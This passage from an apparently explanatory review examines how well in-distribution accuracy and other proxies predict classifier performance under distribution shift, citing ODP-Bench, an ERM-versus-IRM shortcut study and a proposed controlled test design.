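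A near-perfect linear relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can also be misleading. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the models received the data as numerical summaries from a language model, many gave the same answer for everyone. These failed models made the relation look stronger than it was. Suppose 50 working models score about 80% without a shift and 70% with one, and each score varies by about a point, with no relation between the two. Another 50 models always give the same answer and score 60% and 50%. In-distribution accuracy then explains 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy among all 100 models, but none among the 50 that work.

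### Where shortcuts spoil the prediction

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for predicting a model's performance on new, unlabelled data. The methods use clues such as the model's confidence or how often different models agree. They have an advantage over the 2023 auxiliary tasks because they can examine the shifted inputs. The benchmark covers 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets, and scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across the models.

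Nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, and nine did so on CIFAR-10 images with added noise or blur. But the ten methods averaged 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on a set of chest X-rays. In these three datasets, a shortcut predicts the label in training, and the test uses only the group that models usually do worst on, such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

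Part of this failure comes from the choice of test set, because every image in the worst group has the same correct label. One method predicts poor performance when a model's answers are distributed differently from the labels in the original data. On a test set containing only waterbirds, it would predict very poor performance even for a perfect model. The method's rank correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96.

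Yu and colleagues checked whether this was the whole explanation. They took five methods that don't need a variety of labels and applied them to a different dataset, one category at a time. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so having a single label doesn't by itself make prediction fail. Averaging their results for the same five methods gives 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on the X-rays. Prediction on the birds and faces is therefore better than the overall averages suggest, but still poor. They attribute this to the shortcuts, which can make a model confident when it is wrong.

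In one comparison of two training methods, the method with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse under shift every time. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for classifying texts. IRM requires training data from at least two environments and penalises a model for using clues whose relation to the label differs between them. They created shortcuts in three ways in each of three text collections. The shortcuts were useful in both training environments, though more so in one, and misleading in the test data.

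ERM had higher accuracy than IRM in-distribution in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower accuracy under the shift, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

In three of the settings, the researchers made the shortcut by selecting which texts to include, without altering any of them. If the text determines the label, this is a covariate shift, so these settings are the closest to what the 2023 proposal covers. The accuracies in percent were:

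| Texts | ERM, no shift | IRM, no shift | ERM, misleading shortcut | IRM, misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News articles | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Nine out of nine is less surprising than it sounds, because the test reversed the very shortcuts that gave ERM its advantage. With a milder shift, the model that is better in-distribution can stay ahead. In a further experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, so that one name usually went with praise and another with criticism. ERM was right about 87.0% of reviews when the name matched the opinion and 57.4% when it was misleading. IRM with a strong penalty scored 72.6% and 67.1%. If a share q of the names are misleading, ERM's lead in points is

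14.4·(1 − q) − 9.7·q

This stays positive until about 60% of the names are misleading, so choosing by in-distribution accuracy would give the better method for any milder shift.

The study trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, and fully trained models may behave differently. It also ranks two training methods, not the features of one model. Its lesson for the 2023 proxy is indirect: using a shortcut raises a model's in-distribution score, but that score can't show how the model will behave when the shortcut fails.

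### A test that could settle the question

A proper test of the proxy would choose features at random from a long list. Computer-drawn scenes would suit this best, because the experimenter can control every factor. Suppose a scene has 20 adjustable factors, and the target is a number that depends on all of them. The experimenter gives each factor a function of randomly chosen difficulty, scaled so that every factor accounts for the same share of the variation in the target. Otherwise a factor could seem safe to shift because it has little effect on the target. No factor is itself the label, so this design avoids the confound in the bird and satellite tests.

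Before applying any shift, the experimenter would record the gap, the error on fresh data and the description length for every factor, with enough replicates to tell them apart. They would also name the main measure in advance.

Each factor would then go through the same series of shifts, for example with density ratios of 2, 5, 10 and 50. Testing only one shift size is not enough, because performance can drop sharply between one size and the next. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), the accuracy of ERM networks at classifying handwritten digits fell as noise increased, from 98.5% at the second noise level to 87.1% at the third and 55.0% at the fourth. If the chosen size fell just before such a drop for one factor and just after it for another, the difference between them would mostly reflect that choice. Training a second network on each shifted mix would show how much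 of the lost accuracy comes from the shift and how much from harder images.

Correlation shifts need a separate test. The experimenter would add factors that have no effect on the target, link one of them to the target in each training run, with the same strength every time, and remove the link at test time. Under the 2023 proposal, factors with a larger auxiliary error should do more harm when their frequencies shift, giving a positive rank correlation between error and harm. The results with language models suggest a negative correlation when links are broken, because networks rely more on shortcuts that are easy to learn. Pooling the two tests could produce a correlation near zero and hide both effects. Combinations of shifts should be tested later, since Jeon and colleagues found them generally harder than single shifts.

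The experimenter should report the rank correlation between auxiliary error and harm across all the factors, with its uncertainty. With 20 factors, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.45 in either direction one time in twenty. With five factors, only a perfect match between the two rankings, or a perfect reversal, would be that unlikely. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several kinds of network, and compare auxiliary error with predictors that need less compute, such as how much each factor varied in training. If those predict harm just as well, there is little reason to train auxiliary networks.
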